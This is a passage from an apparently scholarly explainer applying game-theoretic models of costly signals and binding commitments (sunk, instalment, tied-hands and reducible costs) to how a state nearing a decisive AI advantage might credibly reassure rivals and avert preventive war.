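# Costly signals and binding commitments of restraint by states that may gain a decisive AI advantage

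## Why a state nearing a decisive AI advantage needs to reassure its rivals

A state that may soon gain overwhelming power from artificial intelligence (AI) can send costly signals and make binding commitments of restraint to try to convince its rivals that it will not use that power to destroy or subjugate them. Scholars of international relations have studied for decades how governments make threats and promises believable, but the application to AI is recent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adapts models from that older literature to a state on the verge of dominance, with the United States as its case.

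In the situation considered here, state A is close to building powerful AI, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks. State B is behind, and its government fears that powerful AI will give A a decisive advantage: enough power to get its way against every rival and to keep that position. The literature usually calls this a "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "strategic monopoly" and lists some routes to it, including sensors that reveal the position of nuclear submarines and a missile defence that can stop any retaliatory strike. If B could not retaliate, A could threaten its survival or sovereignty. Here, exploiting the advantage means making such threats, which Patell and Guest call "trampling".

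B can still act before A gains a decisive advantage. A preventive attack is one made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Against an AI project, it could range from covert sabotage of a training run to missile strikes on data centres or general war. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that merely pursuing such dominance could tempt rivals to strike while they still can. Analysts disagree about how likely this is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers may dismiss the danger as science fiction, but also that they might risk nuclear war once they took it seriously. The problem exists even if a decisive advantage is technically impossible, as long as B believes strongly enough that A could gain one.

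Suppose A intends to show restraint, which here means not exploiting a decisive advantage even when able to, rather than not building powerful AI. If B attacks anyway, both suffer a war over a danger that did not exist. A therefore has a strong reason to tell B its true intentions, but convincing B is difficult. A commitment is a pledge about future conduct, and it is credible if rivals expect A to keep it. Game theorists apply a stricter test, under which keeping the pledge must be in A's own interest when A has to act on it.

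### Cheap talk, types and signals

Game theorists call a bare promise "cheap talk", meaning a message that requires no sacrifice to send and doesn't limit what the sender can do later. Cheap talk can be informative when the parties' interests overlap, or when different kinds of sender want different responses. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) explains that it fails when every kind of sender wants the same response, because they will all send whatever message produces it. A state near a decisive advantage is in this position because, whether it is benign or predatory, it wants its rival not to attack. Both kinds of state will therefore promise restraint.

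This situation can be described as a signalling game, in which one player, the sender, knows something about itself, called its type, that the other player, the receiver, does not. The sender chooses a signal, and the receiver observes it, revises its beliefs and acts. Here A is the sender, and its type is either restrained or aggressive. B is the receiver, and decides whether to attack or wait. In an equilibrium, neither player would gain by acting differently, and the receiver's beliefs fit what each type of sender does.

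Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, gave the classic example of a costly signal. Suppose half the applicants for a job will produce 1 unit of value for the employer and half will produce 2, but the employer cannot tell which are which. Education in this example teaches nothing useful, but it is harder for the less productive applicants. An amount y costs them y, and costs the more productive only y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive applicants would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 if they studied, so they take the lower wage of 1 instead. More productive applicants end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 if they study, so they do. The employer can then tell the two types apart by their education, and its belief about what a diploma means turns out to be right. This is called a separating equilibrium. Any threshold between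 1 and 2 units sorts the applicants in the same way.

If the threshold is only 0.4 units, both groups find it worthwhile to study. Since everybody then has a diploma, the employer can't use it to tell the groups apart and pays every graduate the average, 1.5. After paying for their education, less productive applicants keep 1.1 and more productive ones keep 1.3, so nobody wants to drop out and this outcome is stable too. A stable outcome in which both types send the same signal is called a pooling equilibrium.

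In Spence's example, education is an informative signal because it burdens the two groups differently. If it burdened them equally, both would make the same choice, and education would not distinguish them, however costly it was. For a state that wants to prove its restraint, the corresponding question is whether there is any act that a restrained government would find worthwhile and an aggressive one would not.

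### Hidden intentions and unenforceable promises

Even a perfectly informative signal would remove only one cause of war. War harms both sides, so it is puzzling that rational governments ever fight. Suppose two states each have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war over a province, and each would suffer losses worth a tenth of the province's value. Any division that gives both more than 40 per cent is then better for both than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops states from finding such a bargain and gave most weight to two answers.

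One cause of war is private information combined with a reason to misrepresent it. Governments know more than their rivals do about their own strength and willingness to fight, and they can gain by exaggerating both in a negotiation. Before the war of 1904–05, Japanese leaders rated their forces more highly than the Russians did. If they had announced how good their army was, the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and if they had explained how they planned to win, the plan might have stopped working. Fearon proved, for a simple model in which one state makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, that adding a round of cheap talk first changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, so long as that state does not pick its demand at random.

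The other answer is a commitment problem. Both sides can see a bargain they would prefer to war, but at least one of them would later have a reason to break it, and no authority above them can enforce it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traced several kinds of war to this problem and showed that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to fighting even when neither side hides anything.

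A numerical example based on his model shows how. Two states, A and B, dispute a territory that yields 1 unit of income a year. A would win a war with probability 0.3 this year and 0.8 in any later year. War destroys a fifth of the territory's value, and the winner keeps the rest permanently. Both governments know all of this.

- If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 units a year.
- If B waits, A will be able to secure 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 units a year by fighting and will accept nothing less. B can then hope for at most 0.36.
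- To buy B's patience, the most A can hand over this year is the whole income of 1.

If B values next year's income at more than about 69 per cent of this year's, it prefers the 0.56 a year it can expect from war to getting 1 this year and 0.36 every year after, so it attacks. Both states would do better with a permanent division of 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A, since war gives A an average of only 0.24 a year. A could sincerely offer that division today, but B can foresee that A will no longer want to honour it next year, when A will be able to get 0.64.

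When both states are patient, Powell's condition for war is that the change in the odds of victory, multiplied by the share of value that survives a war, exceeds the share that war destroys. In the example, the first quantity is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the second is 0.2, so the condition is met. A slower shift or a more destructive war would have kept the peace. An AI breakthrough that took a state from rough parity to dominance in a few years would be a very large and fast shift by historical standards.

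Fearon notes that the declining state in such models attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, not because it expects an invasion later. His example is 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise moderation in the Balkans to avoid a preventive war, but once it was stronger it would have been tempted to press its advantage, so the promise was hardly worth making. German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would give way, and Fearon concludes that the preventive motive made them more willing to risk war but did not cause it by itself. That is a reason to treat fear of a rival's AI more as something that would aggravate a crisis over, say, territory than as a sufficient cause of war.

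The distinction between the two causes matters because more openness resolves only one of them and can make the other worse. In Powell's example, British officials in the late 1930s did not at first know how far Hitler's ambitions went, and they made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. Britain became more willing to fight as it learned that no concession it could accept would be enough. Transparency about intentions helps a state whose intentions are reassuring and whose rival expects them to last.

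The same literature also hints at a remedy. A rising state can gain by limiting its new strength or passing some of it to others, because this may avert an attack. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. Under it, a power that won territory was expected to let its neighbours make matching gains.

### Power shifts and type shifts

AI adds two difficulties to the general problem. Patell and Guest call them the power shift problem and the type shift problem.

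The power shift problem is that penalties and evidence that matter today may matter little once the state is far stronger. A government's good behaviour while other states can still punish it is weak evidence of what it would do if they could not. A deposit of many billions of dollars looks like a serious stake now, but if powerful AI brings enormous economic growth, the state might forfeit it without much regret. Losing a good reputation abroad may also hurt less when a state no longer needs anyone's cooperation. In Powell's model, the shift in power tempts a state to break its promises. Patell and Guest argue that the same shift also weakens the penalties that might have deterred it.

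The type shift problem is that a restrained government may become aggressive, or an aggressive one may replace it. Standard signalling models treat the sender's type as fixed, and Fearon's account of preventive war likewise assumes that motives never change. Real governments lose elections, dismiss ministers and change their minds. A rival may also suspect that a government will want to dominate others more as it becomes more able to do so. No official has ever held this kind of power, so nobody's record shows how they would handle it. B might therefore believe an honest signal of restraint and still attack because of who may be in office in five years.

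Because of these difficulties, B may want to verify three things: what AI systems A has, what A's government intends (its type), and what A will do once it is stronger. The first includes whether the systems B knows about have dangerous capabilities and whether A has others in data centres B doesn't know about. Evidence on one of these questions does little to settle the others. For example, an inspector could count every chip in the country without learning anything about the government's motives. A spy with a full transcript of cabinet discussions could report on the present cabinet's intentions, but not on what a future cabinet would do.

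Patell and Guest consider two ways for state A to reassure its rivals. It can try to convey its intentions, or it can change its own future choices so that exploiting the advantage becomes unattractive or impossible. An informational signal is a costly act that may reveal A's intentions but leaves its later options just as tempting. An incentive-altering commitment makes exploitation less attractive to whoever governs later, so it does not depend on any particular leader's good character. Patell and Guest argue that restraint should be compared with other ways to avoid a preventive war, such as preserving a balance of AI capabilities or agreeing not to build the most powerful systems, but they do not claim it is the best. In their account, a state reassures its rivals for its own sake, to avoid a war that would do it great harm even if it won.

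### Why governments are the main actors

Promises of restraint by the US government matter even though companies are building the country's most advanced AI. An act that threatened another country's survival would presumably come from a government, above all from its armed forces, and the government can obtain the means without owning the laboratories. In 2025, the US Defense Department made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military uses of AI. Ties between the government and AI companies could also become much closer as the technology becomes more strategically important.

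Rivals act on what they believe about a company's ties to its government. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the superhuman Go-playing program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind. The writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A government that truthfully denied controlling a company's AI might therefore reassure nobody, since a rival could reasonably answer that the government could take control later. Company conduct still matters because companies decide how their systems behave and hold much of the evidence a rival would want to see.

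### The standard example

The game that Patell and Guest analyse has three steps. First A, which knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, chooses a signal. B sees the signal and either attacks or waits. If B waits, A obtains a decisive advantage and then either exploits it or does not. They leave the payoffs as symbols, requiring only that exploitation hurt B more than war would. The standard example puts numbers on them:

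- War costs each side c = 10.
- An aggressive state gains V_D = 50 from exploiting its advantage, and a restrained state gains nothing from it.
- The victim of exploitation loses V_B = 100.
- Peace without exploitation counts as 0 for both.

The figures are illustrations and not estimates of anything. Before A adds any signal or penalty, the outcomes are these:

| Outcome | A, if restrained | A, if aggressive | B |
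|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| B waits, A does not exploit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B waits, A exploits | 0 | 50 | −100 |

If an aggressive A reaches the last step, it will exploit its advantage, because it gains 50 by doing so and 0 by holding back. A restrained A gains nothing from exploitation and holds back. B does not know which type it faces. If B believes that A is restrained with probability π, its expected loss is 100 × (1 − π) from waiting and a certain 10 from attacking, so it waits only if π is at least 0.9. Both types of A want B to wait, so both would promise restraint if they could do so without giving anything up, and such a promise therefore leaves π unchanged.

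Both causes of war appear in the table. If A is restrained but B puts π at 0.8, B attacks because it doesn't know A's type, and a signal that revealed it would spare each side a loss of 10. If A is aggressive and B knows it, B still attacks, even though both would be better off at 0 than at −10. A would agree not to exploit its advantage in return for not being attacked, but once B has held off, A gets 50 by exploiting the advantage and only 0 by keeping the agreement.

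The symbol m stands for the size of the signal or penalty that A adds to this game. Its effect depends on when A incurs it and whether A's later conduct changes the amount.

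## Four kinds of costly signal

Researchers first worked out how the timing and conditions of a cost affect a signal by studying threats rather than promises. After 1945 the United States had to persuade its rivals that it would go to war for distant allies. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on credible threats, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with a solution from game theory, in which a state makes its commitments more believable by tying its own hands so that it can't easily back down.

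Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared tying hands with sinking costs. A leader ties hands by creating a penalty for failing to carry out a threat. The usual example is a public threat, because voters may punish a leader who makes one and then retreats. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. A leader sinks costs by spending money now that can't be recovered, and the usual example is mobilising troops. An audience cost makes only retreating worse, whereas a pure sunk cost makes fighting and retreating worse by the same amount and so does not affect the choice between them.

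In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. A leader who means to fight loses nothing by tying hands as tightly as possible, so a rival can take a half-hearted public threat as a sign of weakness. Leaders also do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing does not seem to apply in every real crisis, and left this as a puzzle.

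### Quek's classification

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two methods differ in two respects at once. A state pays a sunk cost now, and nothing it does later changes the amount. It pays a tied-hands cost later, and only if it breaks its word. Treating these as separate questions gives four combinations, two of which the earlier literature had not named:

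| | Later conduct does not change the cost | Later conduct changes the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| **Paid later** | Instalment cost | Tied-hands cost |

The first sustained application of this scheme to AI was *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Five months earlier, *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) had proposed a signalling framework for AI companies and the institutions around them. Each of the four kinds of cost has military and AI examples:

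- Sunk costs: the United States sinks a cost when it builds a nuclear base in another country to show that it would defend that country. In AI, CSET's examples include large investments in facilities for testing models.
- Instalment costs: the United States then has to keep the base running. Quek estimates that a NATO base with 20 nuclear warheads costs about $260 million a year to maintain. For comparison, the special infrastructure for holding such weapons at existing air bases cost $384 million in total. A government could similarly commit itself to years of spending on tools that keep account of the AI chips in its data centres.
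- Tied-hands costs: a leader publicly threatens to fight and expects voters to punish a retreat. The AI counterpart suggested by Patell and Guest is a public vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other states' sovereignty.
- Reducible costs: a government that builds bomb shelters pays for them at once, but recovers some of the expense if war comes, because it suffers fewer losses. In AI, a state could place assets in escrow, meaning that a third party holds them, and get them back only if it does not exploit its advantage.

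Quek lists three ways in which a state that threatens war can recover a reducible cost. It may have paid early for something it would need in a war anyway, such as weapons. It may have spent the money on something that reduces the damage from war, such as shelters. It can also recover a political cost, as when a government loses popularity by raising taxes for defence but regains support if war breaks out and the decision looks wise.

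The weakness of instalment costs, compared with sunk costs, is that the state may stop paying them. Quek therefore distinguishes instalments that a state cannot escape, for example because dismantling a base would cost more than running it, from those it could cancel. Cancellable instalments, such as a twenty-year programme of AI inspections that any future legislature could defund, need to be backed by some other penalty.

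CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that carry a cost for the sender if it backs down. This definition fits tied-hands and reducible costs well, but a state bears sunk and instalment costs even if it keeps its word. The type of cost can also depend on the promise. CSET lists investment in more interpretable AI models, whose workings are easier to understand, as a reducible cost. Such models may repay the investment by being more useful, but they would do so whether or not the state exploited a decisive advantage, so for a promise of restraint the investment is closer to a sunk cost.

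### Informing a rival and changing incentives

The standard example shows what separates the two columns of Quek's table. Suppose that A is aggressive, B has waited, and A has sent a signal of size m = 20. A now compares its total payoff from exploiting its advantage with its payoff from holding back:

| Cost added by A | A exploits | A holds back | Gain from exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
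| Sunk or instalment cost of 20 | 30 | −20 | 50 |
| Tied-hands cost of 20 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Reducible cost of 20, fully recoverable | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Sunk and instalment costs are therefore purely informational signals, and they probably can't reveal even the type of a state nearing a decisive advantage. Tied-hands and reducible costs can also serve as incentive-altering commitments, because they reduce the gain from exploitation, here from 50 to 30. An aggressive A would still exploit, since it prefers 30 to 0, but a larger penalty of the same kind could deter it.

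International relations scholars have long made this distinction. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, says Fearon's two methods clarified the difference between signalling and commitment, which earlier writers had often confused. Sinking costs is a way to signal, and tying hands is a way to commit.

Tied-hands and reducible costs have the same effect on the last step of the game but differ in what B has to believe. With a tied-hands cost, B must expect somebody to impose the penalty on A after A is overwhelmingly strong. With a reducible cost, A has already paid, and B only has to be sure that A cannot take the money back by force or fraud.

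Reducible costs also suit promises of restraint better than threats. The supplement to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* points out that a state making a threat gets a fully recoverable cost back if it ends up fighting, but loses the whole outlay, such as the cost of unused shelters, if the threat works and the rival backs down. A state that promised restraint would recover its payment in the peaceful outcome it hopes for.

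### Signals that combine several costs

Few real signals fit a single cell of the table. Fearon himself thought there were few pure cases of sunk costs, and mobilising troops is not one of them. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) argues that mobilisation both sinks costs, because the state pays for it whatever happens, and ties hands, because a better chance of winning makes fighting more attractive. In a model that includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. Mobilisation that the public can see may also create audience costs.

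During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States incurred several kinds of cost within days. On 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba. His advisers expected it to last for some time, so it carried instalment costs as well as immediate ones. Kennedy also evacuated military families from the American base at Guantánamo, which would have made a war less painful but no easier to win. Quek classes the evacuation as a reducible cost, along with an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Soviet military intelligence reported the hospital order shortly before the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed a peaceful settlement on 26 October. This is at most suggestive evidence that the signals influenced him, because he learned at about the same time that American forces had gone to their second-highest level of alert and that an invasion might be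 close.

Scrapping weapons is a more natural signal for a state that wants to reassure a rival. Suppose A destroys missiles worth 8 to it and would have to spend 15 on replacements before it could threaten B. The 8 is a sunk cost, while the 15 is an obstacle to aggression because it lowers A's gain from exploitation from 50 to 35. If powerful AI later allows A to build the replacements for 1 instead of 15, the gain rises to 49 and almost nothing remains of the commitment. This simple case of the power shift problem suggests that B should care less about how many weapons A destroys than about how long A would need to replace them with its future AI systems.

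Disarmament has drawbacks even for a state with good intentions. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) argues that this is typical of reassurance. A pure tied-hands signal penalizes only a state that breaks its word, so an honest state loses nothing by sending it. The best-known signals of peaceful intent, such as cutting forces or forgoing offensive weapons, restrict a state's capacity for aggression but often leave it more exposed to its rival and to third parties. Honest states may therefore hesitate to send strong signals, and dishonest states can easily copy weak ones.

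A pause in AI training is harder to classify. While it lasts, A gives up revenue and technical progress, which are instalment costs, but A can usually resume training whenever it likes. A powerful system finished a year late would be just as useful for subjugating a rival as one finished on time. The delay may give B time to catch up, which would make a decisive advantage less likely, but by weakening A rather than by giving a strong A reasons for restraint. If A has publicly promised to pause, the pause also has a tied-hands component, because breaking the promise may damage A's reputation.

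AI companies offer some evidence about such pauses. In one case study, CSET compared two companies' attempts to show that they took safety seriously. OpenAI published a "system card" describing the risks of its GPT-4 model and the tests it had run. Researchers welcomed the card, but CSET judged that it did less to show a broader commitment to safety, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier and set off a rush among its competitors. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. CSET counted the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost and thought the delay had made its commitment to safety more credible.

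The delay did not bind Anthropic's later decisions. In early 2026 the company narrowed the conditions under which it would hold back a model that could pose a catastrophic risk. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), the revised policy promises such delays only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The earlier delay was a real sacrifice, but it was a poor guide to what the company would promise three years later under stronger competition. A government could revise its own pause in the same way.

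B might also misread the motive for a pause. Yoder notes that the receiver of a reassuring signal often can't tell which issue prompted it. A government might stop a training run because it feared an accident, because voters objected to the electricity costs, or because it wanted to calm its rivals. Only the last reason has much to do with how the government would treat a defenceless B.

The sender of a signal may also incur costs that it did not plan for, and these need not make the signal more convincing to the intended rival. CSET's case study of "democratic AI" gives an example. The US government had presented its AI policy as an expression of human rights, privacy and civil liberties. CSET thought that this sent a strong message about American values, but that it could also alienate partners who did not share them and invite accusations of hypocrisy.

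### Experiments on credibility

Quek tested the four kinds of cost separately in survey experiments on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. All participants read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person to one kind of cost and to one of three amounts, 0, 2 or 10, on a scale from costless to extremely costly. In the reducible-cost version, for example, X had already incurred a cost of 10 and would recover all of it by carrying out its threat. Participants rated how likely X was to do so, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely), as a measure of the threat's credibility.

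| Kind of cost | Mean score at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 | Statistically significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 10 against 0; 10 against 2 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 10 against 0; 10 against 2 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | 10 against 2 only, and marginally |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | All three |

Small sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs did not raise credibility. Scores were slightly lower at a cost of 2 than at 0, although these differences could easily be due to chance. Quek sees this as support for Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal suggests a lack of resolve. High costs did raise credibility, but the difference between a high instalment cost and none was not significant. Only reducible costs raised credibility at each step. Quek suggests that people may find it natural for a state to act in the way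 that gets its money back, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

Comparisons between the four kinds of cost are less clear than comparisons within each. A threat that costs nothing should score the same whichever kind of cost it lacks, but mean scores at a cost of 0 ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That 1.34-point gap is larger than the effect of the highest cost in three of the four experiments, so the wording of the descriptions probably influenced the answers. At a cost of 10, reducible and tied-hands costs were about equally convincing, at 4.95 and 4.91. Reducible costs had the larger effect mainly because their score at a cost of 0 was lower.

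An earlier experiment by Quek, in which participants played a signalling game for real rewards, gives another reason for caution. Players with more to fight for were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but receiving these signals did not make the other players more likely to give way.

A more serious limitation here is that Quek tested threats of war, not promises of restraint. Yoder gives a reason to expect different results for promises. A growing state that threatens to fight today will be even more willing to fight once it is stronger, so the shift in power that undermines promises of restraint makes threats more believable. Domestic audiences may also forgive a broken promise to a rival more readily than an empty threat.

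### How prior beliefs affect the reading of a signal

The formal models assume that people who start with the same belief draw the same conclusion from a costly signal. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) tested this assumption with two survey experiments on the American public. The experiments concerned the 2015 agreement under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, so their evidence is closer to the problem of restraint than Quek's. People tended to accept information that fitted their outlook and to dismiss information that did not. Those who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so costly signals drove opinions further apart.

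In the standard example, B waits only if it puts the probability that A is restrained at 0.9 or higher. Suppose one of B's ministers puts it at 0.85 and another at 0.50, and a costly gesture by A raises their estimates to 0.93 and 0.52. The gesture persuades the minister who was already nearly convinced but hardly affects the one more inclined to attack. Whether it prevents a war depends on which minister has more influence over the decision.

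Other experiments point to a similar bias against good news. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on Americans, participants saw the mobilisation of even a small part of a foreign army as hostile, but did not see the removal of a large part as conciliatory. In an experiment by Kertzer and coauthors, groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then changed their views less when they received new information. Governments usually decide on war in groups, so this result may matter more for B than any finding about individuals. Quek cites evidence that leaders and ordinary citizens respond to costly signals in much the same way, but most of this research has studied Americans, and the United States would need to reassure foreign governments.

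## Whether a price paid in advance can show restraint

Even a rival that reads signals without bias has to consider which kinds of state would send them. Patell and Guest modelled a state A that pays a sunk cost, which it cannot recover, before its rival B decides whether to attack. They proved that no such payment can show B whether A is restrained or aggressive, because an aggressive A gains more from B holding off and so will pay at least as much as a restrained one.

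### The game with a sunk cost

The order of moves is the same as in the standard example: A sends its signal, B attacks or waits, and if B has waited, A exploits its advantage or holds back. A also knows π, the probability that B gives to A being restrained before it sees the signal. The signal here is a payment of m, which can be zero, and it lowers A's payoff by m in every outcome:

| Outcome | A, if restrained | A, if aggressive | B |
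|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks | −c − m = −10 − m | −c − m = −10 − m | −c = −10 |
| B waits, A holds back | −m | −m | 0 |
| B waits, A exploits | −m | V_D − m = 50 − m | −V_B = −100 |

Game theorists solve such a game from the last move backwards. At the last move, an aggressive A gets 50 − m if it exploits its advantage and −m if it does not, so it exploits its advantage however much it has paid. B can work this out, so it still waits only if it puts the probability that A is restrained at 0.9 or higher. A payment is useful to A if it can raise B's estimate to that level.

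In a separating equilibrium, a restrained A would pay m and an aggressive A would pay nothing. B would wait if it saw the payment and attack if it did not. For this to be stable, neither type may prefer to act like the other:

- A restrained A ends up with −m if it pays, and with −c if it refuses and B attacks. It pays only if m ≤ c.
- An aggressive A ends up with −c if it refuses. If it pays, B mistakes it for a restrained state and waits, and A ends up with V_D − m. It refuses only if V_D − m ≤ −c, which means m ≥ c + V_D.

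Since V_D is greater than zero, no payment meets both conditions. In the standard example, m would have to be both at most 10 and at least 60. The reverse arrangement, in which only an aggressive A pays, also fails, because A would be paying to identify itself as a target.

In Patell and Guest's full proof, an aggressive A imitates a restrained one if the payment is below c + V_D, and a restrained A would rather fight than pay if it is above that amount. They also give a shorter argument based only on how A ranks the outcomes. An aggressive A likes exploitation best and war least, so it will always imitate whatever prevents war. This ranking is not quite enough for sunk costs, since a payment above 60 would make even successful exploitation worse than war. The full proof covers this case by comparing amounts.

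Patell and Guest also considered an aggressive government A that would suffer a loss r if it left its advantage unused, because B might later build powerful AI of its own. The result for sunk costs stays the same, because an aggressive A that gains the advantage exploits it and so never suffers r.

### How much each type would pay

A restrained A pays only to avoid a war in which it would lose 10. An aggressive A pays to avoid that loss and also to gain an opportunity worth 50. The restrained state will therefore pay at most 10 and the aggressive state at most 60, so the aggressive state will match any price the restrained state can accept.

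Spence's more productive applicants could separate themselves from the others because education cost them less. Sobel explains that separation typically needs a systematic relation like this between types and signals, called the single-crossing condition. If a lower type is just willing to send a larger signal in return for a better response, a higher type must strictly prefer to do so. With sunk costs of restraint, the relation is reversed, because the aggressive type gains more from a better response. If a payment would make B ten percentage points more likely to wait, that increase is worth 1 to a restrained A and 6 to an aggressive one.

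Patell and Guest looked for signals that reveal A's type completely, but the same comparison also rules out signals that reveal it partly. Suppose that in a stable outcome A sometimes pays 2 and sometimes 5. Nobody would pay the extra 3 unless it made B more likely to wait. If that improvement were worth 3 to a restrained A, it would be worth more than 3 to an aggressive A, so an aggressive A would never pay only 2. B could then conclude that anyone who paid 2 was restrained and would always wait, so nobody would need to pay 5. If only an aggressive A paid 5, B would attack whoever did, and A would do better to save the money. The same reasoning works for any two amounts, so both types must pay the same and B learns nothing from the payment.

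The amount both types pay depends on B's initial estimate, π. If π is below 0.9, a payment common to both types leaves that estimate unchanged and B attacks, so neither type pays anything. If π is 0.9 or higher, B is willing to wait without a signal. Outcomes in which both types pay the same amount, up to 10, can still be stable if B would treat a refusal to pay as proof of aggression, but B then learns nothing from the payment about which type it faces.

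It is doubtful that B should read a refusal that way. Sobel describes a stricter test for beliefs, condition D1, under which the receiver attributes an unexpected act to the type with the most to gain from it. Suppose the customary payment is 8 and A pays nothing. If A is restrained, paying would leave it with −8, so it would risk refusing if the chance of B waiting were at least 20 per cent. If A is aggressive, it expects 42 from paying and would need a chance of about 87 per cent. Under D1, B therefore attributes the refusal to a restrained state, and the custom breaks down.

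Large sacrifices can make matters worse. Suppose B puts π at 0.8 and is about to attack, and A unexpectedly destroys assets worth 30. If A is restrained, it can end up with −30 at best, which is worse than the −10 it would get from war. If A is aggressive, it could end up with 20. The intuitive criterion, another test that Sobel describes, rules out any type of sender that could not have gained from the act, whatever the receiver's response. B should therefore conclude that A is aggressive. Any surprise sacrifice between 10 and 60 has this effect, because only a state that expected to exploit its advantage could gain from it.

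Under condition D1, smaller gifts also raise this suspicion. A surprise payment of 6 makes sense for a restrained A only if it has at least a 60 per cent chance of stopping the attack, whereas a 10 per cent chance is enough for an aggressive A.

To make these inferences, B has to know how much a restrained A fears war. Otherwise it can't tell that 30 is suspiciously generous. A real government would have only a rough idea of this. The result about small payments is more robust, because it assumes only that an aggressor has the same reasons to want peace as everyone else, plus one more.

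### Why the same payment can support a threat

Scholars who study threats view sunk costs more favorably, and an example with similar numbers shows why. A state wants to protect an ally from a rival that will attack only if it expects no resistance. A committed defender values the ally at 80, while a half-hearted defender values it at 10. War would cost the defender 20 and give it an even chance of keeping the ally.

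If the rival attacked, a committed defender would fight, because it would expect 0.5 × 80 − 20 = 20 from war and 0 from giving way. A half-hearted defender would expect 0.5 × 10 − 20 = −15 from war, so it would give way and get 0. Preventing the attack is therefore worth 80 − 20 = 60 to the committed defender and 10 − 0 = 10 to the half-hearted one. The limits on what each would spend are again 10 and 60, but now the honest sender has the higher one. A defender that spends 30 on fortifying the ally shows that it is committed, even if the fortifications are militarily useless.

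Patell and Guest trace the contrast to risk: a state with a decisive advantage runs almost none when it turns on a rival, whereas a state that carries out a threat in an ordinary crisis has to fight a dangerous war. Dishonest senders also want different things in the two cases. A state that bluffs about defending an ally doesn't care much about the ally, while one that pretends to be restrained cares a great deal about what it will be able to do if the pretence works.

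Threats do not always favour the honest sender, however. If the two defenders valued the ally equally and differed only in how much they would suffer in a war, the half-hearted one would gain more from deterrence, because war would be worse for it and it would otherwise have to give up the ally. It would then outbid the committed defender, just as an aggressive A outbids a restrained one. The advantage goes to whichever type gains more from the response the signal is meant to produce.

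### Instalments

An instalment cost falls due later, and in Patell and Guest's model A does not incur it if war breaks out first. If B attacks, A therefore gets −c instead of the −c − m it would get with a sunk cost. The other payoffs are unchanged. A restrained A still compares −m with −c, and an aggressive A still compares V_D − m with −c. No separating equilibrium exists, because m would still have to be at most 10 for a restrained A to accept it and at least 60 to deter an aggressive A.

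The delay does reduce what A risks when it makes the offer. If A sinks 6 up front and B attacks anyway, A loses 16. If A has only promised instalments worth 6, it loses 10. This makes the offer safer for both types, and so a little closer to cheap talk.

Another difficulty is that the model assumes A pays what it promises. Suppose A promises ten yearly payments of 1 and gains a decisive advantage after the third. A restrained A pays all ten, but an aggressive A can stop after three if nobody can make it continue. The promise then costs a restrained A more than three times as much as an aggressive A.

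Patell and Guest see one remaining use for such payments: they could raise the audience cost of going back on a public pledge. Voters may object more strongly to a broken promise if their government has also spent a lot of money on it. The voters' anger would then be the deterrent, and the payment would work as part of a tied-hands signal.

### When separation returns

Patell and Guest's published model assumes that A is certain to gain a decisive advantage if B waits, that war hurts both types equally, and that a given signal costs both types the same. None of these assumptions is obviously true. Extending the model to relax each one shows how much the result depends on it.

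Suppose first that the advantage arrives only with probability q. If B waits, an aggressive A can expect qV_D − m, so the most it will pay falls from c + V_D to c + qV_D. With q = 0.5 its limit is 35, and with q = 0.1 it is 15. A restrained A will still pay no more than 10. The aggressive A's limit is higher whenever q is above zero, so payment still doesn't signal restraint when it is uncertain whether AI can deliver a decisive advantage. Doubts about the advantage may make B more willing to wait, but B can have them without any payment from A.

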